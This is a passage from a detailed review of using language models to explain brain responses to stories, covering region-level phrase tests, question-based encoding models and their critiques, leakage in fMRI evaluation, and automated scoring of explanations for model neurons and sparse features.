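To explain a region, Antonello and colleagues average the predictions of its voxels' encoding models. If region $R$ has $|R|$ voxels and $f_v(x)$ is the predicted response of voxel $v$ to text $x$, the predicted response of the region is

$$f_R(x) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{v \in R} f_v(x)$$

This average takes in text and returns one number, so it is also a text module, and SASC can explain it in the usual way. The scanner test is the same as for a voxel, except that it uses the region's average response.

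Averaging also reduces noise. In the single-voxel experiments, the reliability of S02's 17 voxels in one session averaged only 0.15. If $n$ voxels share a signal and have independent noise, the reliability of their average is

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.15$, averaging 20 voxels gives a reliability of 0.78. The real gain is smaller, because neighbouring voxels share some of their noise and don't all respond to the same text.

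Those differences between voxels can also make a region harder to explain. If half of a region's voxels respond only to recipes and the other half only to chess openings, the region is polysemantic even though each voxel responds to one topic. When Antonello and colleagues mapped the results voxel by voxel, some regions contained patches that responded much more strongly than the rest.

### Eight known regions

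The researchers first tested eight regions of S02 that they had located in separate scans. The table gives the phrase for each region.

| Region | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | body parts |
| Parahippocampal place area (PPA) | scenes and settings |
| Occipital place area (OPA) | direction and location descriptions |
| Retrosplenial cortex (RSC) | travel and location names |
| Intraparietal sulcus (IPS) | descriptive elements of scenes or objects |
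| Posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS) | verbal interactions |
| Occipital face area (OFA) | personal growth and reflection |
| Superior premotor ventral area (sPMv) | time and numbers |

All eight regions responded significantly more to their own paragraphs than to the others, and RSC had one of the stronger effects. This is a better success rate than for single voxels, where about a fifth of the driving scores weren't positive. Lower noise probably explains some of the improvement.

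Antonello and colleagues say the phrases match earlier findings. This is clearly true of "body parts" for EBA and "scenes and settings" for PPA, but less clear for OFA, which responds to pictures of faces. Paragraphs about "personal growth and reflection" raised OFA's response, perhaps because they describe a person, even though the phrase isn't about faces. A phrase can therefore pass this test without matching the region's best-known role.

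The phrases for such regions also seem less settled. An earlier version of the preprint gave "conversational transitions" for OFA and "dialogue and responses" for sPMv. Only the later list specifies S02 as the participant, so the earlier one may include phrases from another participant.

Because several of the phrases are about places, the researchers added instructions to keep the paragraphs distinct. They told GPT-4 not to mention any locations in paragraphs for the five regions outside the place network, and not to use specific names such as "New York" in paragraphs for PPA and OPA. These instructions also make the test easier for the place regions, because much of the comparison text mentions places less than an ordinary story would.

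### Separating three place regions

PPA, OPA and RSC respond when people look at pictures of scenes, but it isn't obvious why they should respond to text. Casto, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain's language system can produce only part of our understanding of language, and that it exports information to other regions that build models of places, objects and minds. On this view, reading about a street would activate some of the same cortex as seeing one.

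*Scene Perception–Memory Pairing Extends to the Superior Parietal Cortex* (Tang, Panek and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of the three regions has a partner area that responds when people recall a familiar place. The partner areas of PPA and OPA lie just in front of them, while RSC overlaps with its partner area. Reading about a place is probably more like remembering one than seeing one, which might be why the effect in RSC was so strong.

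The paragraphs that Antonello and colleagues wrote for each of the three regions raised the responses of all three. The phrases were correct in the sense that text fitting them raised the response, but they didn't show how the regions differ. To find a difference, the researchers looked for phrases that would raise one region's response and not the other two. One way to do this is to run SASC on the difference between a region's predicted response and the average for the others. For $k$ regions, this difference is

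$$g_R(x) = f_R(x) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{S \neq R} f_S(x)$$

The difference is again one number for each text, and SASC's phrase for it should describe what sets the region apart.

For RSC, the phrase changed from "travel and location names" to "location names". Antonello and colleagues suggest that RSC, OPA and PPA all respond to travel, while names matter more to RSC. The new phrase was "spatial positioning and directions" for OPA and "unappetizing foods" for PPA.

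The researchers then wrote stories that separated these topics. Place names and directions usually occur together in speech ("take the interstate to Hartford"), so 20 hours of podcasts may contain too few examples of one without the other. A language model can easily write a paragraph full of place names but no directions.

In S02, the new phrases worked for RSC and PPA, but text about spatial positioning and directions still raised the responses of all three regions. In S03, all three phrases worked. Across the original and new phrases, S02 and S03 had the same phrase in four of six cases. Microsoft Research writes that GCT "teased the three apart", which is true of S03 but only partly true of S02.

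Vision research gives some independent support for two of the new phrases. *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* gives everyday examples of the three regions' proposed roles: RSC helps people find a hotel six blocks away, OPA helps them tell whether they can walk to the left or the right, and PPA helps them tell whether they are in a kitchen or a forest.

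"Location names" fits the role of RSC fairly well, because a name like "Tokyo" brings to mind where a place is without describing what it looks like. "Spatial positioning and directions" fits OPA, although it didn't separate OPA from the others in S02. Directions may be a poor way to separate OPA from RSC, because following them often involves thinking about a map as well as the path ahead.

The comparison also leaves out a fourth scene region, recently identified in the superior parietal cortex. According to Tang and colleagues, this region, like OPA, responds to movement through a scene from the viewer's perspective. Text that separates OPA from PPA and RSC might not separate OPA from this region.

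### "Unappetizing foods" in a place region

The phrase for PPA is much stranger, but it doesn't mean that PPA responds more to spoiled food than to places. Suppose that text about places raises PPA's response by 1.0 and the responses of OPA and RSC by 0.9 each, while text about spoiled food raises PPA's response by 0.3 and doesn't affect the others. The difference is 0.1 for places and 0.3 for food. A search for what sets PPA apart will therefore choose food, even though PPA responds more than three times as strongly to places. (These numbers are invented.)

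Anatomy may explain why PPA responds to food more than the other two regions do. In *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They found two strips of cortex that respond especially to food, one on each side of the fusiform face area (FFA), a region that responds to faces. They then scanned four new people with greyscale pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds, and again found food-selective cortex between FFA and PPA. The part nearer PPA responded more to wider views of food-related places than to close-ups of food.

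If the boundary of S02's PPA includes a little of this food-selective cortex, the region's average response will include some response to food. Subtracting the responses of OPA and RSC removes much of the response to places that all three share, but leaves the response to food. The phrase would then correctly describe the difference between the three averages, but that difference would reflect where the boundary lies more than how PPA processes places. Alternatively, some voxels in PPA may respond to both food and places.

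Neither possibility explains why the food should be unappetizing. Jain and colleagues deliberately included pictures of food that wasn't especially appetizing, and found that cake, pizza, sandwiches and broccoli all engaged the food-selective areas. SASC may have produced too narrow a phrase because the highest-scoring sequences happened to be about unpleasant food. Testing paragraphs about delicious food, and others about disgusting things that aren't food, would help show whether the response depends on food, unpleasantness or both. Comparing the PPA voxels nearest FFA with the rest of PPA would test the boundary explanation.

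### Searching for small regions in prefrontal cortex

Besides testing known regions, Antonello and colleagues used GCT to look for new ones in prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They laid out a grid of candidate locations, found phrases for them, and kept the candidates with the highest stability scores, which measure how closely two encoding models agree. They then wrote stories for these candidates and tested them in the scanner.

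The tests succeeded for 47 of 73 candidates in S02 (64%) but only 21 of 128 in S03 (16%). If success means passing a significance test at the 5% level, about four candidates in S02 and six in S03 would pass by chance even if every phrase were worthless. Both counts are well above those levels, although neighbouring candidates may share noise and so succeed or fail together.

The successful themes included dialogue between people (with words like "said" and "told"), clock times ("one o'clock") and numeric measurements ("50 feet"). Microsoft Research describes these as new "micro-regions" that no one had been looking for. The results for S02 are promising, but the low success rate in S03 makes it hard to say whether most people have such regions.

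The difference between the two people is also a reason for caution about the stability filter, because more candidates passed it in S03 but far fewer of them succeeded. S03 kept just as still in the earlier experiment and had slightly better encoding models, so neither head movement nor poor prediction is an obvious cause. The two encoding models may have shared more mistakes in S03, the filter may have been less strict for S03, or each candidate may have had too little text to show an effect.

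A good next step would be a new scan with new stories, testing only the candidates that succeeded. Some of the 47 probably succeeded by luck, and the strongest results are likely to be weaker the second time. The stories should also include close alternatives to each explanation. For example, clock times and measurements both contain numbers, so a region that responds to clock times in particular should respond less to "50 feet" than to "one o'clock". If it responds equally to both, "numbers" would be a better explanation.

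### Whether five language regions are alike

Antonello and colleagues also tried to separate the five regions of the language network. As with the place regions, they looked for phrases that would raise one region's response above the average of the others. This time, the paragraphs mostly did not have that effect in either person, which the researchers take as evidence that the five regions respond to much the same things.

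This argument assumes that GCT would have found text that separates the regions if any existed. The place regions provide a rough check on that assumption, because vision research gives independent reasons to think they differ. GCT found a separating phrase for them in five of six attempts. The attempt for OPA in S02 failed, but a similar search succeeded in S03, so GCT probably missed a real difference.

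Differences between language regions would also be harder to find with GCT. SASC searches for a topic shared by sequences of up to three words, but language regions might differ in how they respond to grammar or sentence length. For example, a list of topics would not show whether one region responds more than the others to the unusual wording that Tuckute and colleagues studied.

Similar regions also leave little for the search to work with. Suppose that the predicted responses of the five regions all vary by the same amount, $\sigma$, and that every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. The standard deviation of the difference between one region and the average of the other four is

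$$\sigma_g = \sigma\sqrt{1.25\,(1-\rho)}$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, this is only 0.35 times $\sigma$. The errors in the encoding models may not shrink as much, so they can make up a larger part of the difference than of the original predictions. The top sequences for the difference may then reflect those errors, and SASC will still produce a phrase for them.

When the researchers wrote paragraphs for each region separately, all five regions responded in similar ways within each person. This is stronger and more direct evidence of their similarity than the failed search, because it doesn't depend on GCT finding the right phrase. But regions scanned at the same time also share noise from head movement, breathing and changes in attention. If someone pays closer attention during one paragraph, all five regions may respond more, which makes them look more alike than they are.

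The responses also differed a great deal between the two people. If the network has one function that everyone shares, it should respond to a given kind of text fairly consistently from person to person. The inconsistency could arise because shared noise, which would differ between people, produced much of the similarity within each person. It could also arise because the network's common function has little to do with topic. Tuckute and colleagues found sentences that raised the network's response in new people, which suggests that people do have something in common, but it is better described as a response to unusual wording than to any one topic.

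Researchers could remove the shared noise simply by having each person read the same story twice, then correlating one region's response in the first reading with another region's response in the second. If this correlation is nearly as high as a single region's correlation with itself across the two readings, the two regions respond alike to that story. This would be a fairer test than using GCT to find a phrase that might not exist, although it would still cover only the kinds of text in the story.

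### Maps of the whole cortex

Although GPT-4 writes each paragraph for one voxel or region, the scanner records the whole cortex. Antonello and colleagues therefore averaged each voxel's response over the paragraphs for each phrase to map where that kind of text raises activity. A researcher who already has a hypothesis could make such a map without first fitting an encoding model, by asking a language model for stories about the topic.

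Some of the maps agree with earlier findings. "Locations" produced strong responses in PPA, OPA and RSC. "Food preparation" activated an area near FFA, close to where Jain and colleagues found responses to pictures of food. Antonello and colleagues say they have the first evidence that this area's preference for food extends to written descriptions. That would fit Casto and colleagues' proposal, since the readers saw only words.

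For a broader check, the researchers compared both people's maps with those from the older word-based encoding model, which had matched "food preparation" well and "surprise" poorly. The average correlation was 0.25 for S02, which was statistically significant, and 0.09 for S03, which was not.

Correlations for individual phrases varied widely around these averages. In S02, the correlation was 0.46 for "measurements" and 0.43 for "laughter", but −0.07 for "death". In S03, it was 0.71 for "agreement and questioning" and 0.53 for "locations", but averaged about zero for the remaining phrases. S03 read fewer stories than S02, so noise may account for many of the low correlations. The comparison is useful because the maps come from new recordings, but it supports some phrases much better than others.

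Synthetic text can also separate topics that usually occur together. Stories about relationships normally contain dialogue and introspection, so Antonello and colleagues asked for text about relationships that contained neither. They isolated the other two topics in the same way. The maps differed more from one another than the topics' usual overlap would suggest, and they were fairly consistent between people. A map for "relationships" made from ordinary stories may therefore partly reflect responses to dialogue.

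### How specific "birthdays" should be

The map for "birthdays" doesn't match any known result, according to Microsoft Research. It had a correlation of 0.32 with the older model's map for "birthday", the fourth highest of the 12 phrases the researchers could compare for S02. The voxel that the phrase is meant to explain also responded more to the paragraphs generated to test it than to the others. "Birthdays" has therefore done fairly well as an explanation in the tests so far, although Antonello and colleagues think the voxel more plausibly responds to social gatherings.

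The agreement with the older model doesn't help us choose between the two phrases, because that model represents "birthday" by the words that tend to occur near it, which probably include words about parties and families. The GCT paragraphs have the same problem.

The method that separated location names from directions could also separate social gatherings from birthdays. GPT-4 could write one passage about a retirement party and another about someone who turns forty alone on a night shift. If the voxel responds only to the party passage, "social gatherings" is the better explanation, whereas a response only to the night-shift passage would favor "birthdays". A response to both would suggest that the voxel responds to a broader topic or to each of the two topics separately.

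Even "social gatherings" might be too narrow or too broad. A voxel that responds to weddings and retirement parties but not to staff meetings may respond to celebrations, and one that responds to all three may respond to groups of people. Each comparison needs its own paragraphs, and this voxel's reliability in a single session is only 0.07, about half the average for S02's voxels. Testing several neighbouring voxels together would reduce the noise if they respond to the same thing.

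Antonello and colleagues also warn that different encoding models could produce different but equally valid phrases, so "birthdays" may be only one of several reasonable explanations. They suggest repeating the cycle, using the results of each scan to revise the phrase and write the next set of stories. For this voxel, the retirement party would be a good starting point for the next cycle.

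## How well verbal features predict brain responses to natural stories

A phrase can reliably raise a voxel's response and still account for very little of what the voxel does during an ordinary story. Suppose that a share $p$ of the readings in a story fit the phrase, and that the response is $d$ standard deviations higher during those readings than during the rest. The correlation between fitting the phrase and the response is then

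$$r = d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The "food preparation" voxel had a driving score of 0.60, which is high for these experiments. If 1% of a story is about preparing food, the correlation between that topic and the voxel's response is 0.06, so the topic explains less than half a percent of the variance. With the average driving score of 0.198, the correlation is 0.02. To find out how much of a response a phrase accounts for, researchers have to predict responses to natural stories from the phrase alone.

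### Predicting unseen scans from SASC's phrases

In an appendix to the SASC paper, Singh and colleagues used the phrase describing each of their 1,500 voxels to predict that voxel's responses to stories. They used the embedding model Instructor to measure how close the phrase was in meaning to the words the person had heard between eight and two seconds before each brain measurement. The closer the meaning, the higher the predicted response. They compared these predictions with recorded responses to three stories that they had not used to fit the encoding models. The average rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, was 0.033, with a standard error of 0.002.

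The average is more than 15 standard errors above zero, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the explanations are somewhat grounded in the voxels themselves. But a standard error of 0.002 across 1,500 voxels implies that the individual correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.08. If they were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the phrases had a negative correlation with their own voxel. The standard error is also calculated as if the voxels were independent, although they come from three people who heard the same three stories. The appendix doesn't include a control in which each voxel is given another voxel's phrase. This would be useful because closeness to almost any phrase might depend on something general, such as how many words the speaker says in six seconds.

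The encoding models of the same 1,500 voxels had an average correlation of 0.35. The phrases reach about a tenth of that correlation, so they explain about a hundredth as much variance. This is a better comparison than published correlations for predicting voxels from language, which Singh and colleagues point out are often between 0.01 and 0.1.

The phrases may capture more than a hundredth of what the encoding models learned, because the prediction method is crude. It uses no brain data to set the timing or size of the response. The three stories may also contain very little text that fits a given phrase. A stronger test would include verbal descriptions as features in an encoding model and use regression to estimate how each one relates to each voxel.

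### Question-answering encoding models

Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, built encoding models of this kind. Instead of the thousands of numbers inside a language model, their features are answers to yes-no questions about the story:

1. GPT-4 writes hundreds of questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" Some prompts ask it to use its knowledge of neuroscience, and others show it sentences from the stories.
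2. For each word of a story, two smaller language models read the ten words leading up to that point and answer every question. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the researchers average the answers.
3. A ridge regression learns how strongly each answer predicts the brain's response at several delays.

The regression works the same way as in the other encoding models, but a person can read what each feature means. A large weight on the question "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" suggests that the voxel responds more when the story mentions a place.

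With 674 questions, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with three people's brain responses to two test stories. Benara and colleagues report that this is 26% better than the older 985-feature word-based model, 5% better than a model based on BERT, and 7% worse than the best model based on LLaMA. The 26% gain matches an average of 0.092 for the word-based model, but one of the paper's tables lists 0.097, which would make the gain about 20%. The same table shows a much larger gain for participant S02 (0.124 against 0.096) than for S01 (0.081 against 0.077).

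A much smaller set of questions performed nearly as well. For S03, 29 questions reached a correlation of 0.122, slightly above the 0.118 of the full word-based model. The question with the largest average weight was whether the sentence expresses skepticism or disbelief, followed by whether it includes dialogue and whether it describes a relationship between people.

This ranking may understate the importance of location. The two lowest-ranked of the 29 questions ask whether the sentence "mentions" a specific location and whether it "references" one. Their answers must be almost identical, and ridge regression tends to divide the weight between features that carry the same information. If the two weights usually have the same sign, a single question about locations would have had a weight of about 1.09 on the paper's scale, where the top question has a weight of 1, so it would have ranked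 first.

The method also depends on the language models answering correctly. Benara and colleagues tested them on the 54 datasets that Singh and colleagues had used to build modules for SASC. The models did fairly well on average but were close to chance at judging whether a text is about math research, because they also answered yes for other texts full of numbers and notation. The questions about stories are probably easier, since they concern only ten words at a time.

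Mistakes in the answers have little effect on prediction. To reduce computation, Benara and colleagues trained one small model to answer all 674 questions at once. It gave the same answer as the larger model 88.5% of the time, yet the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction combines many questions and many stretches of text, so individual errors tend to cancel out. Good prediction is therefore weak evidence that any particular question was answered correctly.

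### From 674 questions to 35

Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, treated each question as a small theory. For example, the theory that some brain areas respond selectively to language about time becomes "Does the input mention time?" They started with 606 questions and used stability selection, which keeps the features that a sparse regression chooses consistently across different parts of the data. This left 35 questions, mostly about touch, visual and spatial detail, numbers, planning, communication, and beliefs or values.

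The 35-question model, QA-35, had an average correlation of 0.097 in the original three people, 13.9% better than the word-based model. The researchers then added five people whose data had not been used to choose the questions. Across all eight, QA-35 did 12.0% better than a model based on LLaMA. When they trained the models on only five stories per person, about 75 minutes of listening, QA-35 did 43.4% better than the best alternative.

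The correlation of 0.097 is lower than the previous year's 0.116, but the two studies processed the data differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. In the earlier study, the word-based model scored 0.097. Differences in processing can evidently change the correlation as much as a better set of features does.

The question-based model also went from 7% worse than LLaMA to 12% better, probably in part because the new participants had only about five hours of recordings each, compared with 20 for the original three. A model with few features is less likely to overfit to noise when data are limited. This is an advantage for a laboratory with little scanner time, but it doesn't show that the questions capture more of what the brain responds to than LLaMA does.

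The researchers also asked 12 experts how important each of the 35 questions would be for predicting brain responses. The experts' ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the questions' predictive performance, which could be due to chance (p = 0.071). They underestimated questions about technical terminology and cultural references. The useful features therefore differed partly from the ones these experts would have chosen, but 12 people are too few to conclude much about neuroscientists in general.

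### One question per voxel

SASC and GCT give each voxel one phrase, so how well a single question predicts a voxel's response is especially relevant to them. In the appendix to the GCT paper, Antonello and colleagues tried each of the 606 questions alone for each voxel and kept the one that predicted best in cross-validation on the training stories. They then compared this single-question model with the full model on the test stories.

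| Participant | Best single question | Full model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| S01 | 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.51 |
| S02 | 0.060 | 0.123 | 0.49 |
| S03 | 0.062 | 0.133 | 0.47 |

The full model is probably the one with all 606 questions, since its correlations are lower than those of the LLaMA-based models for the same people. In each person, a single question reaches about half of the full model's correlation, so it explains about a quarter as much variance.

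Antonello and colleagues take this as evidence that many voxels are polysemantic. If a voxel responded only to food preparation, and one question identified food preparation perfectly, the other 605 answers would add only noise. The full model predicts better, so the other answers must carry further information about the voxel's response. If the voxel also responds to, say, family conversations, the answers to questions about relationships and dialogue would provide that information.

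But a voxel with only one meaning could produce the same gap if each question measures that meaning imperfectly. Suppose that the voxel responds to social gatherings, and that ten questions (about parties, shared meals, groups of friends and so on) each have a correlation of $\rho$ with whether the text describes one. If their errors are independent, the average of $k$ such answers has a correlation of

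$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho^2}{1+(k-1)\rho^2}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and ten questions, this is 0.88. One question would therefore do 57% as well as all ten, even though the voxel responds only to social gatherings. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but the full model uses 606 questions.

Yes-no answers also don't capture how much a passage concerns a topic. A recipe and a passing mention of toast might both get a yes to a question about food, though several related questions together could distinguish them. The extra questions may also pick up something other than meaning, such as faster speech during dialogue.

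The full model did better for 79% of voxels (70% in S01, 82% in S02 and 85% in S03). The lack of improvement in the remaining fifth may not have a single explanation. If neither model predicts a voxel's response, chance decides which one scores higher, and S01, where the models are weakest, also has the most voxels without an improvement.

Checking which second question improves the prediction most could help separate these explanations. If the best question for a voxel is about cooking and the most useful addition is about meals, the first question was probably just imprecise. If the most useful addition is about clock times, the voxel is more likely to respond to two things. In the scanner experiment with two phrases per voxel, usually only one phrase worked, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the second phrase may have been wrong.

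Whichever explanation is right, a single yes-no question leaves out much of what verbal features can predict. "Food preparation" may accurately describe what a voxel responds to, but it is unlikely to describe it fully.

### Do questions predict better than a language model?

In April 2026 the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase published *Open review of Singh, Antonello and colleagues*, a detailed review of the 35-question study, on his website. He likes the work and generally believes the results. He would accept that QA-35 predicts about as well as a language model's features and is easier to interpret, but he doubts that it predicts better.

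His first reason is that the advantage varies from person to person. The supplementary brain maps show that LLaMA clearly predicts better in S03. QA-35 does better in S01 and S02, but its advantage in S02 disappears when the researchers fit the models to all voxels instead of a compressed version of the data. The average gain of 12% is hard to interpret because which model predicts better depends on the person and on how the data are processed.

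Singh, Antonello and colleagues reduced each person's roughly 100,000 voxels to 100 components, as Benara and colleagues did, then fitted the models to those components and converted the predictions back to voxels. A component is a pattern of activity that many voxels share. If this compression removes finer differences between voxels, it may remove variation that a model with thousands of features could have predicted. Nastase asks how much of the original variation the 100 components keep, and suggests fitting the main models directly to the voxels.

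The researchers also gave LLaMA only ten words of context, to match the ten words used for the questions. Nastase calls this a handicap but doesn't expect longer context to make a huge difference. The LLaMA-based models that Antonello and colleagues built for GCT averaged about 0.13 in the same three people, well above QA-35's 0.097. The models and the processing differed in other ways too, so context may not be the main reason for the gap. But the comparison suggests that the LLaMA model QA-35 beat was weaker than those the same research group can build.

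Another difficulty is that the researchers chose the 35 questions using all of the training data, then tested how well the model works when trained on only five stories. For the original three people, the five-story result therefore benefits from 20 hours of recordings per person. It is still useful to someone who wants to apply these 35 questions to a new person, but it doesn't show that five stories would be enough to find the questions.

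As a control, Nastase proposes using the same selection procedure to choose 35 features from LLaMA. If these features do as well as the 35 questions when data are scarce, the questions' advantage comes from their small number rather than from being expressed in words. He also suggests fitting the questions and the LLaMA features together to measure how much each predicts that the other doesn't.

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. Nastase estimates from the graph that the 43% improvement with five stories is a rise in correlation from about 0.015 to about 0.025. (These readings are only approximate, since they imply an improvement of more than 43%.) At that level both models predict almost nothing, and the practical difference is small.

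The questions did worse on electrocorticography recordings, which measure activity through electrodes placed directly on the brain and can follow changes far too fast for fMRI to detect. Singh, Antonello and colleagues used recordings from 1,268 electrodes in nine people who had listened to a 30-minute podcast. A model that combined the 35 questions with features describing the sound of the speech roughly matched one based on GPT-2 XL at many time lags.

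On their own, however, the questions were among the weakest models, about as good as features for grammar or single words. Nastase concludes that the sound features account for much of the combined model's performance. The researchers reasonably point out that they had chosen the questions to predict fMRI. Still, the questions showed no advantage with only half an hour of listening, even though a compact model should have one on such a small dataset.

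These objections weaken the claim that questions predict better than language models, but they don't undermine the more useful finding that a few dozen readable features predict nearly as well. *SCRIBE* (2026), one of several recent attempts to improve on the 35-question model, uses it as the baseline for a new set of interpretable features. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) starts from the language model instead and replaces its dense activity with sparse features. This avoids the need to think of the right questions in advance, but somebody then has to explain the features, with all the difficulties of explaining SAE features.

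### Whether the weights describe the voxels

Each question's regression weights can be drawn as a map of the cortex, which allows natural stories and synthetic text to be compared directly. Singh, Antonello and colleagues used two hours of GCT stories with paragraphs written for individual questions, including some recordings from the earlier GCT experiments. They compared S02's average response to each question's paragraphs with that question's weights.

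The correlation across the whole cortex was positive for 33 of the 35 questions and averaged 0.16. Among the 1% of voxels that the model predicts best, it averaged 0.43, although only eight of the 35 correlations were individually significant. The weights therefore contain information about which text raises a voxel's response, but for most of the cortex they poorly predict the results of synthetic text tests.

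Two other checks gave similar results. The weights correlated at 0.17 on average with maps from Neurosynth, a database that combines published brain-imaging studies by keyword, and the correlation was positive for 26 of the 27 questions with a matching keyword. Some matches were loose. For example, studies tagged "time" may be about timing a movement. Each person's weights also correlated at 0.30 on average with those of the other two people.

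Nastase's deeper objection is that even a reliable map may not use the brain's own categories. Suppose that a model has one feature $c$ for cooking and another $f$ for family, and that a voxel's predicted response is simply $c$. A different researcher might use the features $s = c + f$ and $m = c - f$. The prediction is then

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}m$$

Both models predict the same response to every text. In the first, the voxel responds only to cooking, while in the second it responds equally to two odd mixtures. We can't tell from the predictions which description is better, so the usual reason to prefer the first is that it is easier to understand.

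Nastase gives an example where the readable description doesn't explain much. While people listened to stories, early visual areas of the brain had positive weights for questions about texture, bodily sensation and introspection. He asks what this could mean, and doubts that a map of "journey" voxels would explain what those voxels do.

This objection matters less if the aim is only to predict which text will raise a response, because both versions of the cooking model make the same correct prediction and a synthetic text test would support both. It matters more if "cooking" is supposed to name something that the tissue represents. If the questions matched the brain's own categories, one might expect a single question to predict many voxels almost as well as the full set. On average, a single question reaches only half the full set's correlation. This is some evidence against a match, although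 imperfect questions could also produce that result.

### When training data leak into the test

All of these comparisons assume that the test responses are new to the model. Some well-known studies of language models and the brain violated this assumption by shuffling individual readings before dividing them into training and test data. Blood-oxygen signals change slowly, so a reading is similar to the ones just before and after it, and shuffling puts many of those neighbours in the training data. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.8, a model could reach 0.8 by copying the previous reading, without using the text.

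In 2025, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues re-examined an influential 2021 paper by Schrimpf and colleagues. That paper had reported that models like GPT predict brain responses better than models like BERT, and that models better at predicting the next word also predict brain responses better. A model that used only the similarity of neighbouring brain readings, with no information about language, could account for both results. When the researchers instead tested on continuous stretches of data, both results effectively disappeared in those datasets.

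In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues* (2025), Nastase agrees with the criticism but warns against applying it to the whole field. His spot check suggested that most published work doesn't shuffle in this way. He also notes that Huth's group, which produced the recordings used for SASC and GCT, typically tests on separate stories.

The fMRI models in this section were tested on stories they weren't trained on, so copying neighbouring readings can't explain the correlations. For SASC and GCT, each person heard two test stories five times and a third ten times, and the researchers averaged the repeated recordings. Benara and colleagues fitted their models to about 80 stories and tested them on two others. The electrode results need more careful interpretation because all nine people heard a single podcast, so the training and test data have to come from the same recording.

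Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues also found that a simple model based on word rate and position in the text could sometimes match language models. Testing on separate stories doesn't remove the effect of word rate, because its relationship with brain activity carries over to new stories. A question about dialogue could therefore predict a voxel's response partly because people speak differently when they quote someone. Including word rate as a separate feature, as Huth and colleagues did in 2016, helps rule this out.

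There are also few test stories. Benara and colleagues use two, which provide only 639 readings, or about 21 minutes. Averaging repeated playings reduces noise, but Nastase points out that it may also remove responses to novelty, since listeners already know the story after the first playing. He suggests reporting results for the first playing alone. The correlations would be lower, but they would reflect responses to a story heard for the first time.

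## How well explanations of model units predict activity and causal effects

Predicting a voxel's response from a phrase is hard partly because brain recordings are noisy. Language models don't have this problem, because researchers can read the exact value of any unit at every token. When a phrase predicts a unit's activity poorly, the phrase may be wrong, the model making the predictions may be too weak, or the unit may do something that no short phrase describes.

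### Simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, tested their explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons by having GPT-4 predict each neuron's activity from its explanation. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure:

1. Software runs 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and records every neuron's activity at every token.
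2. For each neuron, it picks the five excerpts with the highest activity at any one token.
3. GPT-4 reads these excerpts, along with the neuron's activity at each token, and writes a short explanation.
4. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It reads the explanation and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token.
5. Software correlates the predicted activity with the real activity.

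The simulation score is the correlation between a neuron's predicted and actual activity. It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the actual activity, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

OpenAI's summary of the work gives results for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 could improve its explanations by thinking of possible counterexamples and revising after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

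Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on smaller samples, with GPT-4 writing the explanations and a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.12 on average. Neurons that had originally scored above 0.35 averaged only 0.23. This drop is probably due partly to the weaker simulator and partly to the winner's curse, since some of the original scores would have been high by chance.

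Five of the researchers also rated GPT-4's explanations of such neurons against the neurons' recorded activity, without knowing which prompt had produced which explanation, and gave them an average of about 4.4 out of 5. People can evidently find an explanation convincing even when a language model can't use it to predict much of the neuron's activity. Either the language model missed what the people understood, or the people were too easily satisfied by examples that fit.

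### Judging passages and marked words

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to make a prediction for every token, and SAEs can have millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler questions. They reasoned that an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activity comes from whether it is active at all.

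In detection, a language model receives an explanation and five short passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those are the words that activate the feature. For example, if the explanation is "food preparation" and the passage is "She chopped the onions and called her sister," the model should select the passage in detection. In fuzzing, it should accept the passage if "chopped" is marked and reject it if "called" is marked.

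Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 70B as the judge would cost an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation would cost $3,600 if the model predicts all the tokens at once, or $18,700 if one by one. The research organisation EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its pipeline, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

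Paulo and colleagues scored each feature on 100 passages that activate it and 100 that don't. They drew equal numbers of activating passages from ten levels of activity, so weak responses counted as much as strong ones. They counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token as active. The table gives the median accuracy; guessing would score 0.5.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
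| Llama-3.1 8B, SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2 9B, SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

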